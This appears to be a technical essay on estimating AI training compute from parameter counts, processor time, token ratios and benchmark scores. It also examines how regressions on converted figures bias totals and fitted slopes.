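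Vision transformers cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. They use most of their weights once per patch, so models that cut images into the same number of patches have nearly the same ratio of operations to parameters. This may be why Desislavov and colleagues found that parameters and operations correlate much more closely in vision transformers than in convolutional networks.

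### Embedding tables and shared layers

Language models first look up each token in an embedding table, which has one row of numbers for every entry in the vocabulary. The lookup copies a row without multiplying anything, so Epoch AI and Hestness et al. both count it as zero FLOP.

Embedding tables can make up most of a small model's parameters. The smallest model in *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), a study of network design, has 9.7 million parameters, of which only 110,900 are outside the embeddings. A larger version has 52.7 million, of which 4.6 million are outside the embeddings. Total parameters grow by a factor of about 5, while those outside the embeddings grow by a factor of about 41.

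Researchers also differ on which parameters they count as embeddings. A language model's output layer has a matrix of the same size as the input table, but unlike the table, it is used in a multiplication, which takes 2 FLOP per weight. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) leaves both the input table and the output layer out of its operation count, while *Mixture of Wide Experts* includes the output layer. Some models use the same matrix for both, which halves their combined parameters without changing the number of operations.

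DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has a much larger lookup table, a 196-billion-parameter memory module that retrieves stored values for short sequences of tokens. The main network has another 552 billion parameters. A database could reasonably record the model's size as 552 or 748 billion parameters, but the module adds almost no computation.

Shared layers have the opposite effect. A network that passes its data through the same layer twelve times stores the weights of one layer but performs the computation of twelve, at 24 FLOP per parameter. ALBERT, a compact language model from 2019, reuses its layers this way, so a conversion based on ordinary transformers would greatly underestimate its computation.

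### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers consist of many parallel subnetworks, called experts. A small component called the router selects only a few of them for each token. The total parameter count includes every expert, but the number of operations depends largely on the active parameters, which are those the model uses for a given token.

Mistral Large 4, a recent example from the French company Mistral, has one trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. Mistral published the weights in October 2026. Excluding attention and embeddings, a forward pass takes about 98 billion FLOP per token, or about 0.1 FLOP per total parameter. Treating the model as dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token, would give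 2 trillion FLOP per token, about 20 times too many.

Models of this type also differ from one another. Kimi K2 has almost the same total as Mistral Large 4, 1.04 trillion parameters, but only 32.6 billion are active, according to the survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026). It therefore needs about a third fewer operations per token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but the same 49 billion active ones as Mistral Large 4. MiniMax-M2 uses 9.8 billion of its 229.9 billion, as its developers state in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). All four models activate between 3% and 5% of their parameters, so a line fitted only to such models could still predict their operations per token fairly well from total size, but it would no longer fit well if dense models were added.

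Designers can choose a model's total parameter count almost independently of the computation it needs. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) describes a series of small models, each trained on 1.6 billion tokens, that all have 81.8 million active parameters but range from 81.8 to 764.6 million in total. Computation would be almost the same across the series, because only the router's operations increase with the total, and there are few of them.

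Active parameters are a far better guide to computation than total parameters, but they include embedding tables, which can distort comparisons. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) describes a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model that both have 1.01 billion parameters. The second has 302 million active parameters, which suggests a 3.3-fold difference in computation. But these counts include input embedding tables, which require no arithmetic and hold 197 million parameters in the dense model and 98 million in the other. Without them, the ratio is 4.0. According to the paper, active parameters and FLOP should not be treated as equivalent when comparing the two types of model.

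A model can even have two active parameter counts. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion parameters per token to read a prompt and 16 billion to write an answer, because most prompt tokens skip the upper half of the network. The higher figure applies to training, because the model has to predict each next token in the text, which requires all its layers.

### When a conversion line is safe

A linear estimate of operations from parameter count works when the models perform about the same number of operations per parameter. Models in one family with a fixed input size usually do, such as ResNets on images of the same resolution or dense transformers with the same moderate context length. Applying ResNet-50's ratio of operations to parameters to ResNet-152 gives 18.2 billion FLOP, 20% below the actual 22.6 billion. But applying AlexNet's ratio to ResNet-50 gives 0.6 billion, about one-thirteenth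 of the actual number.

Fitting one line to several model families can also produce a slope that holds for none of them. In Hestness and colleagues' data, every family has a slope of 1 on logarithmic scales. Suppose a dataset consists of ResNets with 100 million parameters and translation models with a billion. By Hestness and colleagues' coefficients, a ResNet takes 111 billion FLOP per training example and a translation model 149 billion. A line through both groups has a slope of 0.13, because the larger models belong to the family that uses each weight fewer times per example. If the sizes were reversed, the slope would be 1.87. More data of the same kind would make the slope look more precise but would not correct it.

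A similar problem arises when researchers fit a line to models from one period and apply it to another, because designs change. Image networks moved away from large fully connected layers after 2014, which raised the number of operations per parameter. In language models, the spread of mixture-of-experts designs has lowered it. A line fitted to dense language models would overestimate the computation needed for most later mixture-of-experts models, by factors of roughly 20 to 30 in the cases above. Because these errors all go in the same direction, averaging over many models does not remove them.

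## How is total training compute estimated when only some details are published?

Many developers publish too little to work out how many passes they ran, even when the number of operations per pass is clear. Researchers can choose between several methods, which require more assumptions when fewer details are published. For its database, Epoch AI uses the developer's own compute figure if there is one. Otherwise it prefers to count operations, and if it can't, it usually estimates compute from processor time. With even less information, researchers have to guess the amount of training data, predict compute from the model's size alone, or infer it from the model's test scores.

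### Counting operations

For dense transformers, the counting formula becomes very short, since the forward and backward passes together take about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token:

**training compute ≈ 6 × N × D × epochs**

N is the parameter count and D is the number of tokens in the training set. If D already includes repeated tokens, the rule needs no separate factor for the number of epochs, and researchers call it 6ND.

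In 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters that it trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI lists the same figure in its table of training tokens per parameter.

For a mixture-of-experts model, N has to be the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 3.4 × 10²⁴ in the table. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10²⁵, about 18 times too much, and would wrongly place DeepSeek-V3 above Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 11 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.

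D is easy to get wrong because a dataset's size can differ widely from the number of tokens a model processes. One model in the European Commission's annex has 2.6 billion parameters and a dataset of 61 billion tokens, but it trained for 164 epochs, processing about 10 trillion tokens in all. Overlooking the epochs would make the compute estimate 164 times too low. Skywork-13B trained on only 53% of the six trillion tokens its developers collected. Papers also report data in units other than tokens. For NLLB, a translation model, Epoch AI started from 18 billion sentence pairs and assumed 20 words per sentence.

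The rule also leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention, so it underestimates compute when the context is long relative to the width of the network. The European Commission therefore limits it to "large" dense models, which it defines as having significantly more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. With a context of 100,000 tokens, any network with more than about 8,300 parameters would meet that definition, including every real language model. The Commission must have meant the network's width rather than its parameter count, because in a model where each token is compared only with earlier ones, the comparisons take as much compute as the weights when the context is 12 times the width.

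Image networks reuse their weights, so their compute has to be counted layer by layer. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) did this in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, which extended Thompson and colleagues' 2020 ImageNet data. They estimated training compute from each model's architecture, dataset size and number of epochs rather than from a regression on model size, and used processor time as a second method. Their estimate for AlexNet is 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, close to the figure of just under 5 × 10¹⁷ calculated earlier from OpenAI's numbers.

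Hand counts are exact in principle, but even specialists make mistakes. In a worked example of a network that processes sequences of images, Epoch AI's guide uses a faulty formula for the convolutional layer that omits the filter size, as the database documentation also does, and gets 7.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for the whole of training. The correct formula, in a table in the same guide, gives about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or 700 times less.

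A second example, the original 2017 transformer in Epoch AI's estimation rules, has a smaller error. The calculation uses 64 inputs for each attention head instead of the network's full width of 1,024. Correcting this raises the total from 7.0 × 10¹⁸ to 9.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, close to the 9.6 × 10¹⁸ from the 6ND rule. The published parameter count is still correct because the example counts the embedding table three times, although the model stores it only once, and this offsets the missing attention weights.

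### Processor time

Some developers say little about a model's design or data but do describe the equipment. Researchers can then use a different formula:

**training compute ≈ processors × time × peak speed × utilization**

The first three factors give the hardware burden. Utilization is the share of their peak speed that the processors actually reached.

Epoch AI's standard example is ImageGPT, a model that OpenAI built in 2020 to generate images. OpenAI's blog post says that the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, the equivalent of one Nvidia V100 processor running for 2,500 days. Epoch AI turns this into FLOP in four steps:

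1. Convert the time to seconds. 2,500 days are 2.16 × 10⁸ seconds.
2. Choose a number format. Processors are faster with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones, and OpenAI did not say which it used. Epoch AI assumes 16-bit, since a company training a large model in 2020 had the staff and the incentive to use the faster format.
3. Look up the peak speed. For a V100 with 16-bit numbers it is 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.
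4. Assume a utilization. Epoch AI picks 30%, the bottom of its usual range, because a V100 reaches its highest speed only if the network's layers have suitable dimensions.

Multiplying the three numbers gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The number format and the utilization are both assumed here, and a wrong assumption about either can cause a large error. For MedBERT, a medical language model trained on one V100 for a week, Epoch AI estimates that the unknown format could change the result by a factor of four. Utilization varies less. In experiments on single processors, Epoch AI measured 30% to 75% for convolutional networks. For large language models on many processors, it cites figures from 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA.

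Outsiders have to assume a utilization rate that developers know. The European Commission works through the example of a language model with a billion parameters whose developers reported 370,000 hours on H100 processors, a later Nvidia chip. It assumes 50% utilization and arrives at about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At 30%, also a common assumption, the result would be 4.0 × 10²³ FLOP. The difference is larger than the 30% error the Commission allows developers.

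When the type of processor isn't published, Epoch AI uses the average peak speed of the processors in papers from the same year, based on 35 publications. These averages jump from year to year. For 16-bit numbers, the average rises from 1.9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in 2017 to 1.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 2018. If a model in a 2018 paper had been trained on processors typical of 2017, the estimate would be almost six times too high.

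Epoch AI compared estimates from counting operations with estimates from processor time for a few models that allowed both, and they differed by at most a factor of 1.7. This is good evidence that the two methods agree for well-documented models. The error is probably larger when researchers have to guess the number format or the processor, but few of those cases allow a comparison.

Part of the gap between the methods can come from real extra computation. To save memory, some developers discard intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. Recomputing all of them adds a second forward pass, which increases the number of operations by a third. Processor time includes this work, but the 6ND rule does not, and the European Commission lets developers leave it out.

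### Known size, unknown data

Many developers publish a model's size but not its training data or equipment. The 6ND rule then lacks D, and a common solution is to assume a ratio r of training tokens to parameters. Since D = rN, the rule becomes:

**training compute ≈ 6 × r × N²**

Estimates usually start from r = 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio of Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained in 2022 to test how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and data. But many developers now train on far more data per parameter, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to use. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of tokens to active parameters in models whose weights anyone can download has grown 3.1-fold per year since 2022. By August 2025, recent models were at about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio, or roughly 400.

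For a model with 70 billion parameters, a ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter gives 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, and a ratio of 400 gives 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The next table applies a ratio of 20 to dense models with known training data. The actual ratios and the listed compute are from Epoch AI's table.

| Model | Year | Parameters (billions) | Actual tokens per parameter | Listed compute (FLOP) | Estimate at 20 tokens per parameter | Estimate divided by listed |
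|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 2022 | 176 | 2 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 10 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 | 20 | 5.8 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.0 |
| Llama 2-7B | 2023 | 7 | 286 | 8.4 × 10²² | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 0.07 |
| Llama 2-70B | 2023 | 70 | 29 | 8.1 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 | 39 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2024 | 32.5 | 554 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²³ | 0.04 |
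| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 2025 | 32 | 438 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²³ | 0.05 |

The estimates range from 10 times too high to 28 times too low. The error can be much larger for very small models. The 600-million-parameter model in the European Commission's annex was trained on 60,000 tokens per parameter, so an estimate that assumes 20 would be about 3,000 times too low.

A more recent ratio of tokens to parameters would help with recent models, but no single ratio fits all models even from one year. The ratios for the two Llama 2 models differ tenfold because Meta trained both on the same two trillion tokens. When a developer uses the same data for every model size, compute grows in proportion to size, whereas a constant ratio implies that it grows with the square of size. If the data for one model in a family are known, it is therefore better to assume the same number of tokens for the others than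 the same ratio. This may also be true beyond a single family, since among 13 models from 2024 in Epoch AI's table, the number of tokens varies by a factor of about 10 and the number per active parameter by a factor of 21.

For mixture-of-experts models, the estimate can use either total or active parameters. For DeepSeek-V3, assuming 20 tokens per parameter overestimates compute by a factor of 16 with total parameters and underestimates it by a factor of about 21 with active parameters. Estimating tokens from total parameters and then compute from active parameters works well for this model. Twenty tokens for each of its 671 billion parameters gives 13.4 trillion tokens, and multiplying by six times the active parameters gives 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, within 12% of the listed figure. Two other models in the table also have close to 20 tokens per total parameter, Hunyuan-Large (18) and Kimi K2 (15.5),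 but this seems to be a coincidence of one period. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens, which is about 80 per total parameter, excluding its memory module, and about 2,800 per active parameter.

### Size alone

A regression on model size can avoid the need to choose a ratio. Thompson and colleagues' 2020 conversion predicted only the operations in a single pass, but the same technique can predict a total over all of training. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) used this technique to estimate that training 5,227 popular models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, emitted about 60,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, give or take 24,000.

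They sorted the models into three tiers by how much the developers had published:

| Tier | Published information | Repositories | Share of estimated emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hardware and running time, or total FLOP | 742 | 33% |
| 2 | Enough to estimate FLOP, but not the hardware or running time | 2,623 | 60% |
| 3 | The parameter count at most | 3,273 | 7% |

There were 6,638 repositories before Wang and colleagues removed duplicates, about half of them in Tier 3. Some estimates in Tier 2 also rest on little information. When an image model's configuration file was incomplete, the researchers filled the gaps with values from a well-known model of the same type. If they could not calculate the FLOP at all, they used the category average.

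For Tier 3 models with a known parameter count, Wang and colleagues used this regression, with natural logarithms:

**ln(emissions) = −32.1 + 1.45 × ln(parameters) + 0.34 × ln(grid intensity) − 1.00 if instruction-tuned**

Emissions are in tonnes, and grid intensity is tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted per megawatt-hour of electricity. The last term lowers the estimate by 63% for models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Models without even a parameter count were assigned the average of comparable models.

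By this equation, a tenfold increase in parameters corresponds to a 28-fold increase in emissions. The slope of 1.45 (standard error 0.054) is plausible as an average. If emissions followed compute exactly, the slope for dense language models would be 1 if developers used the same amount of data for every size, and 2 if they increased data in proportion to size. The grid intensity coefficient of 0.34 (standard error 0.25) is less plausible. The same amount of electricity causes twice the emissions on a grid that is twice as carbon-intensive, so the coefficient should be close to 1 when other things are equal. The low estimate suggests that the equation omits something that varies with region, such as how long developers train.

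A precise slope does not make predictions for single models accurate, and Wang and colleagues give neither an R² nor the number of models behind this fit. Their evidence on accuracy comes from an experiment in which they hid known information. They took a random 70% of the Tier 1 models, deleted the details that a Tier 2 or Tier 3 model would lack, and estimated the emissions again. They measured the relative error, which is the size of the error divided by the true value:

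| Information kept | Models | Median relative error | 90% of errors below |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP (as in Tier 2) | 312 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Parameters (as in Tier 3) | 123 | 0.99 | 1.92 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that Tier 3 estimates are informative and "predictive at the order-of-magnitude level". Relative error cannot support this conclusion, because it treats overestimates and underestimates differently. An estimate five times too high has a relative error of 4, but one five times too low has an error of only 0.8, and no underestimate can have an error above 1. Estimating every model's emissions as zero would give a median error of 1.00 and a lower error than the regression at the 90% mark. The researchers also seem to have tested the regression on models they used to fit it, which would make the results look better than they would be for new models.

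Because its coefficients are published, the equation can be checked against Meta's Llama 2 models, whose emissions Meta disclosed. With the world-average grid intensity that Wang and colleagues use by default, it predicts 1.6 tonnes for the 7-billion-parameter model and 46 tonnes for the 70-billion-parameter model. Meta reported 31 and 291 tonnes, so the predictions are too low by factors of 19 and 6. Wang and colleagues estimated 33 and 327 tonnes using the fuller information available for these models, so the error comes almost entirely from relying on size.

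Llama 2 may be unusual, since Meta trained these models on much more data than most developers of similar-sized models on Hugging Face could afford. Tier 3 probably consists mainly of small models, and their share of total emissions may well be small. But the 7% figure depends partly on this regression. If the regression underestimated emissions for Tier 3 as a whole by a factor of 10, the tier's emissions would rise from about 4,000 to 42,000 tonnes, and the estimate for the whole collection would grow by more than half.

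Emissions also differ from compute because they depend on the efficiency of the processors and the data centre, and on the grid. For mixture-of-experts models, Wang and colleagues multiply the estimate by 1.5 to allow for the time that processors spend exchanging data. This adjustment is reasonable when estimating energy but would be an error when counting operations.

### Benchmark scores

Companies with closed models often publish neither size nor data, but anyone with access to a model can test it. Larger training runs tend to produce higher scores, so researchers can estimate compute from benchmark scores. Epoch AI collects scores on many benchmarks for models with known compute, then fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark that relates score to compute. It uses each curve to estimate the unknown model's compute from its score. To check the result, it repeats the procedure with some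 of the benchmark results left out. If it knows something about the company's equipment, it combines that with the estimate.

The curve is nearly flat at both ends, so very high and very low scores are of little use for estimating compute. If the curve is a standard logistic function running from 0% to 100%, a one-percentage-point error at a score of 98% changes the logarithm of the estimated compute about 13 times as much as the same error at 50%.

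The method also assumes that the unknown model uses compute as efficiently as the reference models. If its developers have found better algorithms or data, it will score higher for the same compute, and the estimate will be too high. To limit this error for leading language models from 2024, Epoch AI used only reference models that were at least about as efficient as Llama 3.

Epoch AI warns that studies of how benchmark scores relate to compute should exclude compute estimates inferred from those scores, because the estimates already assume the relationship. A model with compute estimated this way lies close to the fitted curve by construction, so including it makes scores look more predictable from compute than they are.

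Inferring a model's compute from its accuracy can also hide progress in algorithms. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ImageNet accuracy every nine months. They could find this only because they had estimated compute independently of accuracy. If they had inferred newer models' compute from a curve for older models, the newer models would have appeared to need the same compute as the older ones to reach the same accuracy.

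Epoch AI's database has a field for the estimation method, so users can filter these values out. Using them in a chart of compute over time is not circular in the same way, but the values would still be too high for models more efficient than the reference group.

### Epoch AI's confidence bands

Epoch AI gives its records one of three labels, each of which stands for a 90% confidence interval:

| Label | Interval, in either direction | Example |
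|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | Hardware and running time published, utilization assumed |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | MedBERT, with an unknown number format |
| Speculative | Factor of about 31 | GPT-4, from second-hand reports on hardware and duration |

Because the factor applies in both directions, the top of the "Confident" interval is nine times the bottom, and the top of the "Speculative" interval is nearly a thousand times the bottom. Even the "Confident" interval is much wider than the 30% margin in the European Commission's guidelines. However, many "Confident" estimates are probably accurate to much better than a factor of 3, since the label also covers figures that developers reported directly.

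The labels depend on judgement about which inputs are uncertain and by how much. Each label covers parameter count, dataset size and compute, and reflects whichever of the three is least certain. A model with a rumoured parameter count would therefore get a low rating even if its compute figure were published.

### What pretraining estimates miss

Most researchers apply the 6ND rule only to pretraining. Developers now often follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers to problems, a program or another model scores them, and the developers adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a shift from scaling up pretraining, which drove progress from 2018 to 2023, to applying large amounts of reinforcement learning to pretrained models.

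The operations in this phase can also be counted. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) does so for GRPO, a common method that samples a group of answers to each problem. Generating an answer takes one forward pass per token, or 2 FLOP per parameter. A second forward pass runs the answer through a reference model, an unchanged copy that keeps the trained model from drifting too far. Updating the weights takes the usual 6. Together these make 10:

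**reinforcement learning compute ≈ 10 × N × problems × answers per problem × tokens per answer**

None of the last three factors follows from the model's size or its pretraining data, so an outsider needs the developers to publish them.

Olmo 3, an open family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is one of the few with detailed training records. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, report that training the shared base of the 32-billion-parameter models took about 1.12 million hours on H100 processors. Later training specific to the reasoning version, mostly reinforcement learning, took another 97,000 hours, or 9% as much.

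The share of operations was much smaller. The reinforcement learning updates covered about 18.7 billion tokens, or 6 × 10²¹ FLOP at 10 FLOP per parameter per token. At 40% utilization, the base would have taken about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so reinforcement learning added only about 0.4%. The processors seem to have reached less than 2% of their peak speed in this phase, although the true figure is higher if the developers discarded many of the generated answers. Morrison and colleagues explain that this phase was slow because the model wrote answers one token at a time, at an average length of over 10,000 tokens, and the processors that updated the weights spent about 75% of their time waiting for them.

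The processor-time method can therefore greatly overestimate reinforcement learning compute if researchers assume the same utilization as for pretraining. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses a lower rate for this reason, giving a range of 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. The Olmo 3 figures fit the appendix's range better.

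Morrison and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning took 17% of all processor time in the project, not counting the generation of training data. That figure includes experiments, which made up 82% of the total. Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at three companies, where final training runs accounted for 10% to 23% of spending on research and development compute. Estimates of training compute are meant to exclude most of the remaining compute. Epoch AI, for example, advises against counting the trial runs developers use to choose a design.

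For leading commercial models, a pretraining estimate may miss much more than it does for Olmo 3. The SemiAnalysis newsletter article *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and improved them only through later training. If so, a pretraining estimate would give them all the same compute. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the company Digital Applied, reports that the code editor maker Cursor disclosed using more compute for reinforcement learning on its Composer 1.5 model than for pretraining the base model. If so, the pretraining figure for Composer 1.5 covers less than half of its total training compute.

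## How large is the error, and what does it do to a fitted trend?

A conversion's accuracy for individual models does not determine whether it gives a good trend. *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (Salerno, 2025) makes the general point that accurate predictions do not guarantee valid conclusions from an analysis that uses them. The analysis can fail because the predictions distort the relationship under study, or because the analyst ignores the uncertainty in the predictions. Both problems can arise when researchers fill in compute figures from parameter counts.

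### Estimates for one model

The ten-network line fitted earlier is typically wrong by a factor of 2.8, or 0.45 orders of magnitude. If its residuals are normally distributed, about two thirds of networks lie within that factor of the prediction, in either direction, and 95% lie within a factor of 7.6, a margin 1.96 times as wide on the logarithmic scale. For a network predicted to need 10 gigaflops, the 95% range is 1.3 to 76 gigaflops.

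Even this range is too narrow, because it leaves out uncertainty in the line itself. Including that uncertainty, as the earlier interval for ConvNeXt-Base did, widens the factor to about 13.

### Totals and averages

Researchers also add converted figures, for example to estimate the emissions of a collection of models. Suppose a line predicts 10 gigaflops for each of two networks, but one needs 25 and the other 4. The errors are equal and opposite on the logarithmic scale, at +0.4 and −0.4, but the two networks average 14.5 gigaflops. Converting a predicted logarithm back into gigaflops gives the median for networks of that size, if the residuals are symmetric. The mean is higher, because a network that exceeds the prediction by some factor adds more operations than one that falls short by the same factor removes.

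The correction follows from writing out the regression with its residual, e. Here C is compute, N is the parameter count, and a and b are the intercept and slope:

**log₁₀ C = a + b × log₁₀ N + e**

**C = 10^(a + b × log₁₀ N) × 10^e**

The first factor in the second line is the usual back-converted prediction. The mean of C is that prediction times the mean of 10^e. For normal residuals with a spread (standard deviation) of s orders of magnitude, this is:

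**mean ÷ median = exp[(s × ln 10)² / 2]**

With s = 0.4, s × ln 10 is 0.921. Half its square is 0.424, and exp(0.424) is 1.53, so an uncorrected total would be about a third too low. *Identifying and Overcoming Transformation Bias in Forecasting Models* (2022) derives the same factor in natural logarithms. It also shows that if the residuals average zero, the mean of their exponentials is at least 1 whatever their distribution, so uncorrected totals tend to be too low.

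| Spread (orders of magnitude) | Two thirds of models within a factor of | 95% within a factor of | Mean ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 (eight-network line) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.02 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.11 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 6.1 | 1.53 |
| 0.45 (ten-network line) | 2.8 | 7.6 | 1.71 |
| 0.8 | 6.3 | 37 | 5.5 |

The formula can overcorrect when the residuals are not normal. *Bayesian Causal Forests for Zero-Inflated Continuous Outcomes* (2026) warns that outliers inflate the estimated spread and therefore the correction. It instead uses Duan's smearing estimator (1983), which replaces the formula with the average of the exponentiated residuals. Here, that means dividing each network's actual gigaflops by its predicted gigaflops and averaging the ratios.

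The ten networks need 138 gigaflops in total, but the line's uncorrected predictions add up to 96, which is 31% too low. Multiplying them by the average ratio of actual to predicted gigaflops, about 1.33, gives 128, which is 8% too low. The normal formula gives a total almost 20% too high, because AlexNet and ZFNet lie far below the line and increase the spread without adding much to the total.

A single correction factor also fails if the scatter differs between groups of models, as *A Debiased Machine Learning Single-Imputation Framework for Item Nonresponse in Surveys* (2026) points out. In a chart of total compute over time, if the scatter around a conversion line grew from 0.2 to 0.6 as designs became more varied, the correct factor would rise from 1.11 to 2.6, and uncorrected totals would understate growth by a factor of 2.3.

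If Epoch AI's central estimates are medians and its confidence bands describe errors that are normal on the logarithmic scale, the mean is about 1.25 times the estimate for "Confident" records, 2.7 times for "Likely" ones and 9 times for "Speculative" ones. A regression on the logarithm of compute doesn't need correcting for this difference between median and mean, because the fitted line predicts the mean of the logarithm.

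### Slopes when size predicts compute

Thompson and colleagues used converted figures to explain accuracy, so the slope matters more than the total. Let x be the logarithm of compute, z the logarithm of size and y the logarithm of the error rate. Suppose that:

**y = α + βx + u**

Here β is the slope researchers want to estimate (−0.11 in the 2020 paper, for an exponent of 9), and u covers everything else that affects accuracy.

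A regression of x on z gives a predicted value, x̂, for each model. The prediction error, e = x − x̂, is uncorrelated with x̂, because least squares guarantees it. Substituting x̂ + e for x gives:

**y = α + βx̂ + (βe + u)**

A regression of y on x̂ gives the correct slope if the terms in brackets are uncorrelated with x̂. The prediction error meets this condition, but u meets it only if size affects accuracy solely through compute and is not linked to anything else that affects accuracy, such as the age of the design.

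*The 'Why' behind including 'Y' in your imputation model* (D'Agostino McGowan, Lotspeich and Hepler, 2023) shows why the scatter around the conversion line does not bias the slope here. In its example, 37.5% of an explanatory variable's values are missing and are filled in with regression predictions. The predictions vary less than the true values, so the variable's variance falls to 0.7 times its true level, as does its covariance with the outcome. The slope is the covariance divided by the variance, so it stays at its true value of 2.

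Epidemiologists rely on the same property when they use regression calibration to correct for inaccurate measurements of diet or blood pressure (Keogh and White, 2014, *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*). The method requires that the inaccurate measurement contain no information about the outcome beyond what the true value contains, which is another form of the condition on size.

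Image networks probably violate the condition, and even a small violation can change the exponent considerably. Suppose that at equal compute, a network with ten times the parameters has a 5% higher error rate, which adds a term of 0.02z to the equation. If researchers convert every model with the ten-network line, whose slope is 0.60, they find a slope of −0.11 + 0.02/0.60, or −0.077, and the exponent rises from 9 to 13. If larger networks instead had error rates about 5% lower at equal compute, the exponent would fall to 7.

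Either sign is plausible. More parameters may help a network even with the number of operations fixed. But AlexNet and other early networks have many parameters for their compute, so a high parameter count can also indicate an older, less accurate design.

### Slopes when researchers invert the line

The result is different if researchers regress size on compute and then turn the line around. The regression has the form z = c + dx + v, where v is uncorrelated with compute. Solving for x while ignoring v gives an estimate, x̃:

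**x̃ = (z − c)/d = x + v/d**

Each estimate is now the true value plus unrelated noise, which statisticians call classical measurement error. The noise spreads the estimates along the horizontal axis without strengthening their link with accuracy, so the fitted line is too flat. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* gives the ratio of the fitted slope to the true slope as the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the estimates.

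That ratio is R² of the conversion line. In this notation R² is d² × var(x) / var(z), and the variance of x̃ is var(z)/d². Dividing var(x) by var(x̃) therefore gives R². If every figure is a conversion, and size again affects accuracy only through compute:

**slope found = β × R²**

**exponent found = true exponent ÷ R²**

For example, Desislavov and colleagues' correlation for convolutional networks corresponds to an R² of about 0.60. With that R², a true slope of −0.111 would appear as −0.067, and the estimated exponent would be 15 instead of 9.

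Converting figures for only some models raises the exponent less. If a share q of the models have converted figures and these models are otherwise like the rest, the exponent is multiplied by 1 + q(1/R² − 1). The table assumes a true exponent of 9 and uses the R² values of the eight-network line, Desislavov and colleagues' larger sample, and the ten-network line.

| R² of the conversion line | A quarter converted | Half converted | All converted |
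|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| 0.60 | 10.5 | 12 | 15 |
| 0.27 | 15 | 21 | 33 |

Thompson and colleagues' supplement is ambiguous about which direction they used in 2020. If they inverted the line, the true exponent was below their estimate of 9. Removing that error should have lowered the exponent, so inversion cannot explain why it rose to 12.1 in the 2022 version, which no longer converted sizes.

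The later conversion, from network operations to hardware burden, raises the same question, because Thompson and colleagues do not state which quantity their line predicts. The line's R² is 0.84, and about two thirds of the points in the hardware regression come from this conversion. If they inverted the line, the correct exponent would be about 9.6 instead of 10.8. Cutting the error rate from 9% to 5% would then take about 280 times as much compute, about half the published factor of 567.

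Reported figures can also contain classical error. If half the papers in a sample counted multiply-adds, the other half counted FLOP, and nobody converted the figures, the mix would add noise with a spread of 0.15 orders of magnitude. In the ten-network sample, where the logarithm of gigaflops has a spread of 0.5, that noise would raise an exponent from 9 to 9.8.

### Which direction suits a single prediction?

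The regression direction that avoids biasing the trend's slope is not always better for estimating a single model's compute. Statisticians have debated this since the 1930s under the name of calibration. *A Dynamic Approach to Linear Statistical Calibration* (2014) credits the inverted line to Eisenhart in 1939 and the direct prediction to Krutchkoff in 1967. Confusingly, statisticians call the inverted line "classical" and the direct one "inverse". Krutchkoff's simulations favoured direct prediction, but later critics objected that it is biased.

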